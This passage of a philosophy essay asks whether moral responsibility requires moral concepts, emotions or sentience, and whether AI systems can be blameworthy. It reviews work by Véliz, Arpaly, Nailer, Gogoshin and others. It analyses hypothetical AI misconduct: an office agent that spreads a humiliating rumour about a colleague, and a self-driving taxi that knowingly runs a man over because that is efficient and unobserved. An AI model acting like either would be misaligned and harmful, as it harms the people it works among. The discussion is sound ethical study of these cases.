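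Semler replies that the blind woman can learn about the moods too. She can find out that blue calms people and which neural mechanisms are responsible, and she might guess that red goes with anger because blood and fire are red. Semler also thinks it too strict to say that someone lacks a concept because she can't make a few inferences. This seems right about colour. If the woman asks for the red scarf and I hand her the green one, she can complain that I gave her the wrong scarf and understand what she is complaining about.

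The analogy has another weakness. The device works because light has a frequency, and wrongness has nothing comparable for a device to detect. An unfeeling agent has to learn what is wrong largely from the reactions and arguments of people who feel, so it may do badly where nobody has reacted yet. Suppose the manager announces that he will publish how long each employee spends in the toilet. A colleague who pictures her own name on the list knows at once what is wrong with this. The agent would have to work it out from what it has learned about Vera, diaries and closed doors. It might well succeed, and it would then be odd to say that it lacked the concept just because it was slow.

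Rodogno also argues that people need emotions while growing up in order to learn what wrongness is. Semler answers that an agent could learn moral concepts from examples or explicit definitions instead. Definitions seem unlikely to work, since philosophers have never agreed on one for "wrong", but examples might.

### Being able to blame

Another argument for moral emotions starts from how people hold each other responsible. Many philosophers explain holding someone responsible in terms of Strawson's reactive attitudes, such as resentment and indignation, and being responsible in terms of self-control, understood as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. On R. Jay Wallace's version, a responsible person need not be capable of any of these feelings. Wallace accepts that someone like Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be responsible without being able to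 hold anyone responsible, himself included.

Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, finds this puzzling. His argument runs:

(1) An agent is responsible only if it can hold itself and others responsible.

(2) Holding someone responsible requires a capacity for moral sentiments, such as resentment and guilt.

(3) So an agent is responsible only if it has a capacity for moral sentiments.

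Russell calls this capacity moral sense. The philosophers he is arguing with already accept (2), so he needs to defend (1). He argues that people who lack moral sense are worse at recognising moral reasons and acting on them.

Russell compares two intelligent people: Jill, who cannot feel fear, and Jack, who has no moral sentiments. Jill can describe what is dangerous and predict how others will react to it, but danger never holds her attention. Jack can follow moral rules, and he knows that breaking them leads to punishment and other people's anger, which he would rather avoid. But he cannot come to share a reproach made against him. Most people who think a reproach is fair find it painful partly because they accept the standard they have broken, and the pain draws their attention to that standard. Russell calls this a feedback loop, which Jack lacks. Children normally learn moral rules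 together with guilt and shame, so Jack must have learned the rules in some other way.

The comparison with Jill makes it plausible that Jack will often miss things. It is weaker evidence that he lacks a concept, because Jill plainly has the concept of danger. She also seems responsible for how she deals with danger. Suppose she takes a friend's child out on a frozen lake, knowing that the ice is thin, and the child falls in. Her lack of fear would be a poor excuse, since she knew about the ice.

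Russell would answer that Jill has other reasons to keep the child safe, while Jack has only rewards and punishments to guide him. But someone could be incapable of resentment or guilt and still want other people's lives to go well. If Jack were like that, he would have a reason not to spread stories about Vera even if he knew he wouldn't get caught. Russell's Jack is a convincing case partly because he seems to lack ordinary kindness as well as moral sentiments.

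Russell's conclusion about Jack is more cautious than (3). He says Jack is not fully responsible, and that it would be a mistake to class him with animals or infants. Ishtiyaque Haji denies even this weaker claim. He thinks an agent could be unable to hold anyone responsible and still have all the freedom, knowledge and authenticity that responsibility requires.

Premise (2) is also open to doubt. The office agent could judge that it wronged Vera, tell everyone that the story was false, and demand that a colleague who repeated it do the same. Wallace would call blame superficial if it had no connection with emotions. Vera might still prefer the agent's response to a colleague's heartfelt remorse if the agent's response got the story corrected sooner.

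### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. It complains about the weather and cries at films, but never feels cold or sad. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a zombie that gives to charity, insults people and protects the weak, and argues that it could not be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms resemble zombies in some respects, because they make decisions that help and harm people without feeling anything.

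Véliz requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some pain is like.

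Véliz also argues, following Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, so an agent needs sentiments too. In her view, a being that feels nothing can have a list of "values" with a number beside each, but nothing on the list matters to it, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives two main replies to the objection that anything that behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. The first is that algorithms follow proxies for morality and will go wrong in unfamiliar cases. For example, a program designed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This is a good objection to a crude program but not to a zombie, which by definition behaves exactly like a moral agent and so would vaccinate the children. Her second reply is that if we blame algorithms, the people who build and deploy them will escape blame. That is a good reason to keep blaming those people,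 but it does not show that only they are to blame, since two parties can both be fully responsible for the same act, as when two burglars commit a burglary together.

She is more persuasive about punishment. Locking up a robot that does not mind it would only look like punishment. If accountability means that others may fittingly make an agent suffer for what it did, an agent that cannot suffer is not accountable. Semler partly agrees, accepting that some ways of praising an agent are out of place if they are meant to make it happy. But Vera can ask for other things, such as an explanation and a correction, which an unfeeling agent can provide.

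Véliz also writes that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. That was true of the recruitment and advertising software she discusses, but today's language models often change what they do when a user gives them a reason. Her main claim depends on whether an agent that has never felt anything can understand why something is a reason to act. The language models' behaviour does not settle this, because a zombie would also change what it did when given a reason.

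### Semler's reply

Semler distinguishes two concepts of pain. I use a first-person concept when I attend to my headache and think about how it feels, and a third-person concept when I say that Vera has a headache. In deciding how to treat other people, we mostly have to take their pain into account, so the third-person concept seems to be the one a responsible agent needs. Semler thinks an agent could have this concept without ever having been in pain.

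This shows that an unfeeling agent can have a concept of pain, but it might be the wrong one. Suppose Vera's colleague Zed is a zombie. When someone steps on his foot, he shouts, pulls it away and limps, but he feels nothing. If the office agent's concept of pain covers only pain's causes and effects, the agent will think that Zed is in pain. If stepping on Vera's foot is bad because it hurts, the agent has missed the difference that matters between her and Zed. Semler could reply that the agent can also learn that pain feels like something to Vera and not to Zed. Similarly, we cannot imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we understand that making it suffer is wrong. Those who think moral concepts must be felt will say that we understand this only because we know what our own suffering is like and suppose that the octopus feels something similar.

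Semler next argues that, since nobody fully possesses any concept, an agent that lacks one part of the concept of pain may still have enough of it. This is true, but it matters which part is missing. Someone can have the concept of chess without having heard of castling, but probably not without knowing that the players are trying to win. Those who think that pain is bad because of how it feels will say that the feeling, which the agent lacks, is more like the aim of winning than like castling.

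Semler answers that the agent still knows enough about pain to know what it ought to do. It certainly knows enough not to push Vera down the stairs. Deciding whether a week of ridicule is worse than a broken wrist is harder, but the agent could ask people who have experienced both. In support, Semler quotes the philosopher L. Dror, who argues that when someone from outside an oppressed group tries to understand the group's pain, the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly what the hurt felt like.

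Semler also appeals to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns anything new when she first sees red, but Semler points out that they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red. If she did, Rodogno is wrong to deny the concept to the blind woman. This argument is convincing for the ordinary concept of red, which people use to ask for a red scarf. But many philosophers think that Mary acquires another concept when she leaves the room, a concept of what red looks like. The example therefore leaves open whether a responsible agent needs the corresponding concept of what pain feels like.

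Semler also argues that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they have not had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. A person's own experience is also often less help than it seems, since having been sad is not enough to understand depression. But as Semler admits, everyone in these examples has felt something, which is all Véliz requires. Semler claims that understanding is possible with no experience at all, though she calls this speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why feeling a little pain would help with morality more broadly.

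The second question has a fairly good answer. Someone who has had a toothache can think of labour pain as much worse and different in kind, and of grief as bad in a way unlike physical pain, whereas someone who has never felt anything has no experience to start from. The first question is harder. A defender of feeling can say that an agent without feeling knows *that* pain is bad but not *why*. However, the agent can follow the explanation "because it hurts", repeat it in its own words and apply it to new cases, which is most of what Hills requires for understanding. It cannot recognise the hurting from its own case, and the two sides disagree about whether blame requires that.

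Finally, Semler returns to the zombie. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible if it has harmed someone, can explain why what it did was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Véliz considers almost the same creature and draws the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the example mainly shows what each already believed. If having a concept is only a matter of how one uses it, a zombie has all of our concepts, but Rodogno denies that use is enough. Still, the example rules out one defence of feeling, that a being without it would make more moral mistakes than we do. The zombie has no feelings and would make the same mistakes as us.

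### Autism, psychopathy and empathy

There are no zombies to study, so some philosophers have compared psychopaths with autistic people, since older psychological literature describes both groups as lacking empathy. Jeanette Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), starts from the common explanation that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Clinicians had said that autistic people lack empathy too, but autistic people are not amoral, so Kennett concludes that empathy is not what makes someone a moral agent. She credits autistic people with a "reverence for reason", a concern to act on reasons that would hold for anyone, and takes this to support Kant over Hume.

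Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that "empathy" covers two abilities. As Semler reports the argument, cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what another person feels or thinks, and affective empathy is the ability to resonate with the feeling. Aaltola holds that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and that the reverse is true of autistic people. If she is right, autistic people are not a counterexample to the claim that moral agency requires affective empathy.

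Experiments give her some support. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard 2013) describes one by Sigman and colleagues, in which parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough that they did, they reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children. Dziobek and colleagues asked people to identify someone's feelings from photographs. The autistic participants did worse than the others, but once they were told the right answer, they reacted about as strongly as the others did. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

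So the older claim that autistic people are indifferent to others' distress is unwarranted. Even the claim that they are bad at reading other people needs care. Bollard describes Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old who left his family during a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel without realising that they would worry. Many fourteen-year-olds who are not autistic have done similar things. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) disputes that autistic people lack moral empathy, and adds that other people are often poor at empathising with them. If two people misunderstand each other, a test that measures only how well one of them reads the other's face will wrongly attribute the whole failure to that person.

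This evidence undermines Kennett's argument, but it does not show that affective empathy is necessary. Psychopaths differ from other people in more than empathy. Semler mentions that they have problems governing their own conduct, and she thinks they may be moral agents who simply behave badly. People who feel nothing for others and still treat them well for moral reasons would be a more useful test. *Feeling for others* uses evidence from a clinical population to argue that a person who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy may still be motivated not to harm others. But Semler thinks that no existing agent entirely lacks affective empathy, so nobody has tested the extreme case.

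Bollard rejects the choice between Hume and Kant. She thinks affective empathy is part of what enables autistic people to act out of reverence for reason. Some Kantians put less weight on feeling. *Compassionate and cognitively diverse* discusses a friend who doesn't feel like visiting you in hospital but does so because it is the right thing to do. Most of us would prefer a friend who wanted to come, but on the Kantian view such feelings are not strictly necessary for virtue. It would be hard to deny that the dutiful friend deserves some credit.

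### Being moved without feeling

The dutiful friend is at least motivated to come. This suggests a position between Véliz's and Semler's, on which having moral concepts requires being moved by them but not feeling anything. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, provides most of the basis for this position. Conceptual role semantics is the theory that the content of a concept depends on its role in a person's psychology. For example, a person has the concept of grass only if she is generally disposed to infer that grass is a plant. Sinclair argues that the role of moral concepts includes connections with motivating states, such as desires and plans, as well as with other beliefs.

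His main reason is that moral judgments are practical. You can rationally say "So what?" when I tell you that an action is unpleasant, but you cannot be quite so indifferent if you agree that it is wrong. A concept connected only with further beliefs would not explain this difference.

Sinclair also uses a story about a twin planet. Suppose I usually call actions right because they have good consequences, while my twin calls them right because they fulfil a duty. If these causes fixed what we meant, then when I called an action right and she said it wasn't, we would be talking about different things. Many philosophers accept that conclusion about "water" on a planet where the rivers contain a different chemical. But my twin and I seem to disagree, and Sinclair can explain this by saying that I am in favour of the action and she is against it.

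Motivating states need not be felt. Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Her desire need not feel like anything to her; it only has to make her look for the marker. If wanting others to be well off can work in the same way, an unfeeling agent could satisfy Sinclair's condition. Véliz would then be right that an agent to which nothing matters cannot act for moral reasons, but wrong that things can matter only to an agent that feels.

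Suppose the office agent says on Friday that telling the story was wrong, then tells it again to a new audience with no more hesitation than before, and treats everything else it calls wrong the same way. It then seems to have learned only which things people call "wrong". If it instead corrects the story, changes the subject when others bring it up, and goes to some trouble to do so even when it would rather be popular, it is harder to see what a pang of guilt would add to its grasp of wrongness. Vera could still reasonably want the agent to feel bad about what it did.

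Sinclair requires only a general disposition to be moved, which other things can override, so a depressed man can know that he ought to ring his mother and still not be moved to do it. An agent that is never moved at all is more of a problem, because on this view it does not really have the concept of wrongdoing. If responsibility requires that concept, the agent would escape blame for humiliating Vera because it cared too little about right and wrong, which is usually a reason to blame someone more. Requiring only that the agent know what other people call wrong, and why they mind, would drop the requirement for moral concepts in Sinclair's sense, since an agent can know all that without having them.

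## The view that responsibility requires few moral concepts or none

People can be moved to do right without thinking about morality. A woman who sits up all night with a sick neighbour may be thinking only that he is frightened, yet she seems to deserve at least as much credit as someone who does it out of duty. Similarly, if a man trips strangers because he enjoys seeing them fall, we can blame him without knowing what he thinks about the morality of tripping. Examples like these lead some philosophers to say that praise and blame depend on what an agent cares about, and that caring requires few moral concepts or none.

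### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly takes her best-known example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner and that stealing is wrong. His conscience torments him, and he sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels bad because he is sure he has done wrong.

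Nailer's thesis *Moral Agency* (2022), which builds on Arpaly's work, quotes her explanation of why Huck does not hand Jim over. Huck has come to see Jim as a person, without noticing the change in himself, and this is largely why he is so reluctant to hand him over. Jim's personhood also makes it wrong to hand him over, so Huck does the right thing for the reason that makes it right. He does not have to know that it is the right reason. Arpaly says the belief that he is acting morally "need not even appear in Huckleberry's unconscious".

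This is a quality-of-will theory. For Arpaly, good will means wanting, for its own sake, to do things with the features that make them good, whether or not one would describe them as good. Someone who gives to Oxfam to help people in need acts from good will, and someone who gives only to reduce her tax bill does not, even if the money does just as much good. A third donor who gives to reduce her taxes because she sincerely believes that minimising them is morally right is mistaken, and her belief does not give her good will.

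An akratic, or weak-willed, person judges correctly what to do and then fails to do it. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia" because he judges badly but does the right thing. One explanation of why he deserves credit is that his conduct reveals his true values better than his opinions do. But *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* concludes that philosophers who explain responsibility by quality of will should stop talking about real selves. That seems wise in Huck's case, since his belief in slavery is as much a part of him as his friendship with Jim.

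Some critics, arguing partly from Aristotle, reply that Huck is blameless but not praiseworthy. They say he is not to blame for lacking the belief that he ought to help Jim, or for failing to act on it. This seems too harsh. Jim overhears the conversation while hiding in the river and thanks Huck for saving him, and it would be odd to tell Jim that his gratitude was misplaced.

A better objection is that good will like Huck's is unreliable. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) uses the last part of the novel to illustrate why conscious moral deliberation is important. Jim is a prisoner on a farm, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer insists on rescuing him as people do in adventure stories, with rats and snakes in the hut and weeks of needless delay. Huck thinks much of this is silly but goes along with it. If he had been able to ask himself whether it was wrong to treat Jim like this,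 he might have stopped it. But he still deserves credit for what he did in the canoe.

Arpaly's argument is convincing if its conclusion is that praise does not require a correct moral verdict. It does not show that praise requires no moral concepts, because Huck has many. He thinks about stealing, promises and conscience, and he worries that he is wronging Jim's owner, who never harmed him. Later he tries the excuse that he is less to blame because he was brought up wicked. He therefore has all the core concepts that the concept-network view most plausibly requires, but misapplies one of them.

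A better test would be a boy who lies to the armed men for the same reason as Huck but has never thought of anything as wrong. A defender of the concept-network view can ask in what sense this boy sees Jim as a person. If he sees Jim as someone who has claims on other people, he has a moral concept. If he sees only that Jim misses his family and is afraid of the men, he needs no moral concept, but a slave-catcher can see the same things. Arpaly's defenders can answer that the boy, unlike the slave-catcher, minds Jim's fear, and that minding is not a concept. This is a good answer, and most people would probably praise the boy, at least for his kindness.

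Arpaly, who made the example of Huck famous, does not go this far. She imagines a parent explaining to a child that the dog that destroyed her favourite toy dinosaur does not understand "mine", "favourite" or "dinosaur". She thinks a dog likewise cannot grasp respect for persons or friendship, or even keep track of them as unsophisticated people do, so it cannot respond to moral reasons. She told Nailer that children become moral agents at around the time they learn to use "it's not fair" correctly. So she seems to think that responsibility requires at least some moral concepts, or something close to them.

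### Wanting other people to feel better

Nailer requires less than Arpaly does. He looks for the simplest abilities that could make praise or blame appropriate, and settles on the ability to have desires about other people's mental states, which he calls basic moral agency. By blame he means only judging that an agent is bad, not resenting, scolding or punishing it. He borrows a comparison from Arpaly to explain why this kind of blame is easy to justify. It is fair to believe that Ron is an idiot if he is one, but calling him an idiot to his face needs a further justification, for example that he just called you a moron.

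Nailer explores what moral desires are about by imagining an incubator thermostat that keeps an egg at the right temperature for hatching. In a loose sense, the thermostat "wants" a temperature that is good for the chick, but it is not a moral agent, even if its sensor measures the chick's body heat. Nailer compares his concern about his feverish daughter's temperature with his concern about the temperature of roast pork. He worries about his daughter because she is suffering, and a thermostat can represent heat but not suffering.

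He argues that respect for autonomy and concern for fairness also involve other minds. A doctor who asks for consent out of respect wants the patient to be able to think about the operation, whereas a doctor who asks only to keep his licence may not care whether she thinks about it. As for fairness, people with more possessions own more atoms, but nobody complains about the unequal distribution of atoms as such, because nobody cares about atoms. To want a fair distribution of something, Nailer concludes, an agent has to think of it as something that people care about. He holds that being able to have desires about others' minds is both necessary and sufficient for basic moral agency, which on his account may begin at about 18 months. (He also accepts Mark Rowlands's claim that some animals act out of compassion, but only for animals that can have desires of this kind.)

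Such desires may already require the concept of distress. Nailer mostly avoids talking about concepts, but he suggests a thin test, on which an agent has a concept if it can tell things of one kind from other things. An agent that wants Vera not to be distressed passes this test, since it must be able to tell whether she is distressed. It is less obvious that the agent must also be able to reason with the concept.

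Nailer's moral agents need at least one concept, that of distress, though it is a psychological concept rather than a moral one. Suppose an agent goes over to anyone who is crying and stays until the crying stops. If it is just as satisfied when the person muffles her sobs with a pillow, it wants to end the crying, not the distress. To want to end distress, it has to treat crying as a sign of something else, which can continue in silence. It also needs some idea of what causes and relieves distress, and it has to be able to recognise distress in people it has never met. An agent that can do all this has the concept of distress by any reasonable standard.

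A defender of the concept-network view will say that the concept of distress is not enough. Vera is distressed by the rumour, and a burglar is distressed because the police have caught him. An agent that understands distress but not wrongdoing has the same reason to comfort both, and cannot see that only Vera has a complaint. It might be kind, and we could praise it for that. But if it made Vera's life worse, she could not expect it to understand why it owed her an apology rather than just comfort.

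Nailer can accept this point, because he also describes a more demanding kind of moral agency, which he calls flexible. Flexible moral agents have beliefs about which actions are desirable, so they can justify what they do and try to become better people. The remaining disagreement is whether basic moral agents are responsible or just good or bad. Basic agency may be enough for blame if blame is only a low opinion of someone. But Strawson thought blame includes a demand for an answer, and it makes little sense to demand one from an agent that cannot justify anything.

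Another problem is that many desires about other people's minds have nothing to do with morality. A poker player, for example, wants her opponent to believe that she has an ace. An agent could have many such desires without being able to care whether anyone suffers. If any desire about another mind were enough for moral agency, the office agent would qualify because it wants its colleagues to be amused. Nailer can avoid this result by requiring the ability to have desires about others' welfare or autonomy, or about fairness, the desires he says have moral content.

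Nailer is also less ready to blame the office agent than one might expect. He blames JoJo, the dictator's son, for meaning to do cruel things, even if JoJo could not have known better. But he agrees with Wolf that an agent that merely lacks good will is to blame only if it could have done better. The office agent did not want Vera to suffer. If it had no way of knowing on Monday what ridicule does to people, Nailer would not blame it for humiliating her. Some versions of the concept-network view also imply that it would not be to blame.

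### Good reasoning in general

Besides caring, one possible substitute for moral concepts is a general ability to govern oneself by reasons, which some philosophers consider enough for responsibility. An embezzler may plan for years, resist the temptation to spend the money early, and change her methods when a new auditor arrives. Because she governs herself so well, it is natural to say that her crimes are up to her, even if moral considerations do not move her. Other philosophers think responsibility also requires an ability to grasp and respond to moral reasons. The two sides disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible, since philosophers often describe them as able to reason about what to do but unable to grasp moral considerations.

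Paul Litton, who describes the dispute this way, points out that it matters only if someone could be fully able to govern herself by reasons and yet truly unable to understand moral ones. He suggests that nobody could, because anyone with the general ability to govern herself by reasons can also understand moral considerations and act on them. Someone who really cannot grasp moral reasons should therefore have wider problems with reasoning, and Litton argues that research on psychopaths supports this.

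This idea has some plausibility even without the research. The embezzler saves for her old age, so she accepts that a pain she does not feel now can give her a reason to act now. She can then easily ask whether other people's pains give her reasons too. She may answer that they don't, because they are not hers, but she understands the question. Litton's argument requires only that she be able to understand and respond to moral reasons, not that she habitually do so.

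Defenders of the concept-network view can accept all of this. If Litton is right, everyone who is good at general reasoning is able to acquire moral concepts, so few agents will meet one condition without the other. But being able to acquire a concept is different from having it. A tourist who could learn Finnish in a year is not to blame if she leads a friend past a Finnish sign warning of thin ice. The office agent was in a similar position until Thursday's explanation.

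### A ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) extend Arpaly's approach to machines. They claim only that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the sense of attributability. They use "blame" to mean a negative judgment of the agent together with disapproval. It need not involve resentment, and it does not imply that the agent deserves punishment or has to explain itself. They think such blame is still useful because people can use it to protest, show what they value, and start a conversation about what happened.

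Their main example is a pair of taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane and cannot drive around him. Turning back would take time, his passengers are busy talking, and nobody else is watching, so Travis runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects a man in the same position, infers that running him over is the most efficient option and that nobody will find out, and runs him over. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, then so is Tesber.

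The argument relies on a principle that they adapt from Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if the explanation of its behaviour is either:

(a) that it has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or

(b) that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Tesber falls under (b), because it does not want to avoid killing people.

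Altehenger and colleagues argue that even a taxi can have desires on most leading theories of desire. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On another, it is to have a learning system that treats the thing as a reward. For example, when Louis steps back at the right moment while dancing with Ella, she smiles, and her smile makes him more likely to step back next time, so he desires smiles. Tesber could learn from profit in the same way. The hardest theory for them is that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. They respond only that nobody yet knows enough about consciousness to rule out that AI systems can have feelings.

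They also have to show that the missing desire explains what Tesber did. Crops may fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to grant eternal life to everything on Earth. Either would have saved the crops, but only rain was a realistic possibility. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, which would have stopped it, so the absence of that desire explains the death. A dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a desire, so the principle does not make them blameworthy in the same way.

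This last step makes blame depend on the wrong things. Suppose the office agent is a machine whose designers nearly gave it a desire not to humiliate people. By this reasoning, it could be to blame for humiliating Vera, but a human with exactly the same thoughts would not be if he or she could not easily have acquired that desire. It is hard to believe that what the designers almost did could make such a difference to what the rumour reveals about the agent that spread it.

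The principle also gives concepts a larger role than it first appears to. Its full version concerns desires for the right or the good "correctly conceptualized". An agent can have such desires without thinking of anything as right or good. If utilitarianism were true, for example, the correct concept would be maximising happiness. But an agent that acts from good or ill will does need some concept of what it wants. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that shows good will because it wants to relieve suffering, which it could not want without some concept of suffering.

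Lacking a desire requires no concepts. Tesber might have no idea of people or death, and might represent the man only as an obstacle that would delay it by four minutes. "Dangerous" would then be a better word for it than "ruthless". Travis is ruthless because he knows he is killing a man and drives on. The example is persuasive because Tesber is described as detecting "a man", so readers naturally assume that it understands roughly as much as Travis does. If it does, the argument for this thin kind of blame is fairly strong. If it does not, a defender of the concept-network view can deny that Tesber was indifferent to the man's life, because it had no idea that his life was at stake.

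### Taking part in responsibility practices

Some philosophers define moral agents by the role those agents play in a social practice rather than by what they understand or want. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi defines moral agents as beings that take part in the practices in which people hold one another responsible. A being can take part either by making moral claims on others, as Vera does when she complains, or by having others address such claims to it, as the office agent does. Behdadi argues that we have reason to treat every being that others can wrong, including dogs and young children, as a possible maker of claims, because otherwise we risk overlooking things that matter morally about it. For example, a nurse who thinks of a confused patient as someone who might object to the way she washes him will probably notice more than a nurse who thinks only about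 his welfare.

This is good advice, but it does not count against the concept-network view. Behdadi says explicitly that we need not always treat such beings as answerable to moral claims themselves. A baby can protest when someone takes away its bottle, but it cannot answer a protest, and blame is addressed to those who can. Behdadi's argument also rests on how the attitude improves the people who adopt it. Treating a patient as a possible critic might make the nurse more attentive even if the patient could no longer object to anything.

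*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that even being answerable requires very little. In one example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it, and the resentment stings, so the man may keep his promise next time. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never minded. According to Gogoshin, praise and blame work directly only on behaviour, and we usually cannot tell whether people behave well for moral reasons or to avoid disapproval. These practices track the capacity to follow moral norms reliably, so a robot with that capacity would be morally responsible, whatever went on inside it.

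Other people's motives can be relevant to blame even though they are hard to see. The friend will stop resenting the man if he learns that the man's car broke down on the way. He will be less grateful if he learns that the man turned up the next time only to borrow money.

Gogoshin's standard also implies that adults who consistently break moral norms are not responsible for doing so, because Gogoshin accepts that they lack the capacity to follow those norms reliably. A lifelong swindler would therefore not be responsible for his frauds, yet most people would blame him more than someone who had cheated once. This is a serious problem for a theory that takes its standard from how people actually hold each other responsible.

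The standard may also implicitly require moral concepts. To follow a norm against humiliating people in situations that its designers never considered, a robot would have to recognise humiliation in nicknames, seating plans and jokes about someone's lunch. A robot that could do this reliably might well have the concept of humiliation, since much of the evidence that people have the concept is that they can do this too.

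Gogoshin concedes that the robots we can foresee will not feel guilt or the sting of blame, and that we cannot forgive them. The reply, drawn from Angela Smith, is that someone can be culpable even when it would be inappropriate to blame him actively. A stranger who behaves badly in a private quarrel can be culpable even though it is not my place to blame him, but somebody else can usually blame him. If it were never appropriate for anyone to blame robots, it would be unclear what calling them responsible added to calling them reliable.

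*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin 2024) starts instead from the assumption that AI systems can neither deserve blame nor be responsible through their quality of will. Gogoshin asks whether the practices of praise and blame are worth protecting, and thinks they are fundamentally flawed. If Gogoshin is right, that is also a reason to be careful about inferring the conditions of responsibility from these practices.

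### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are often willing to blame machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half of the versions, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water and that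 he wanted to.

Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Leaving aside the effects of the other factors, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22 per cent in ratings of blame. The kind of agent he was accounted for almost none of the variation in wrongness and about 4 per cent in blame. When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed that he knew, even if he was a robot. On average, they did not think that any of the three wanted to pollute the water.

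Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people meant this literally. They offered four descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind: that he knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred to say that it "knew", in quotation marks, or that it had information. Stuart and Kneer found no significant difference of this kind between the robot, the human and the company.

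Unexpectedly, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company, and less than they blamed the robot whose pollution the rain had washed away. The second difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people want to find a human who will take responsibility, so they play down the robot's part.

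These results do not show that it is fitting to blame robots. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge this, but add that blaming machines could gain moral and legal significance if enough people do it. It could certainly gain legal significance, since courts in medieval Europe tried and hanged pigs for killing children, but that did not make the pigs guilty. Participants also read that the robot knew about the pollution and could make its own decisions, so their answers are evidence of how people would judge such a robot, not of whether one exists.

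The effect of the weather is another reason for caution. Whether it rained had nothing to do with what the robot understood or cared about, so if people blamed the robot less because the season was dry, the drop did not reflect a difference in how blameworthy it was. A philosopher who thinks that responsibility depends on our practices has to say which of our reactions are mistaken, and cannot do so by counting them.

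The experiment also did not vary whether Jarvis had any moral concepts. Participants may have assumed that anyone who knows he is poisoning a village's water also understands that this is a reason to stop. A more revealing experiment would tell half of them that Jarvis knows people will fall ill but has no idea why that should count against using the fertiliser. If they blamed Jarvis as much as the other half did, defenders of the concept-network view would have to argue that ordinary blame is often mistaken. If they blamed him less, that would suggest that people ordinarily assume some moral understanding when they blame someone.

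## Whether all responsible people distinguish guilt from shame, fairness from justice, and pain from anguish

If people assume that those they blame have some moral understanding, it matters how detailed that understanding must be. On a strict concept-network view, a responsible person must be able to tell guilt from shame, fairness from justice, and physical pain from mental anguish. To judge this view, we need to know what someone would get wrong without these distinctions, and whether whole societies manage without them.

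### Guilt and shame

Philosophers who write about guilt and shame often start from Gabriele Taylor's *Pride, Shame, and Guilt* (1985). She calls them emotions of self-assessment, because anyone who has them is judging herself. On her account, as Ingram explains it in *Deontic Moral Experience* (2018), a person who feels guilty thinks she has done something forbidden. She need not think it harmed anybody, or even that the prohibition makes sense. A man who has given up his childhood religion may still feel guilty about missing church, although on reflection he sees nothing wrong with it. Someone who feels ashamed, according to Taylor, sees herself as a more critical observer might, and thinks less of herself as a result. So a boy can be ashamed of his stammer even though he has nothing to feel guilty about.

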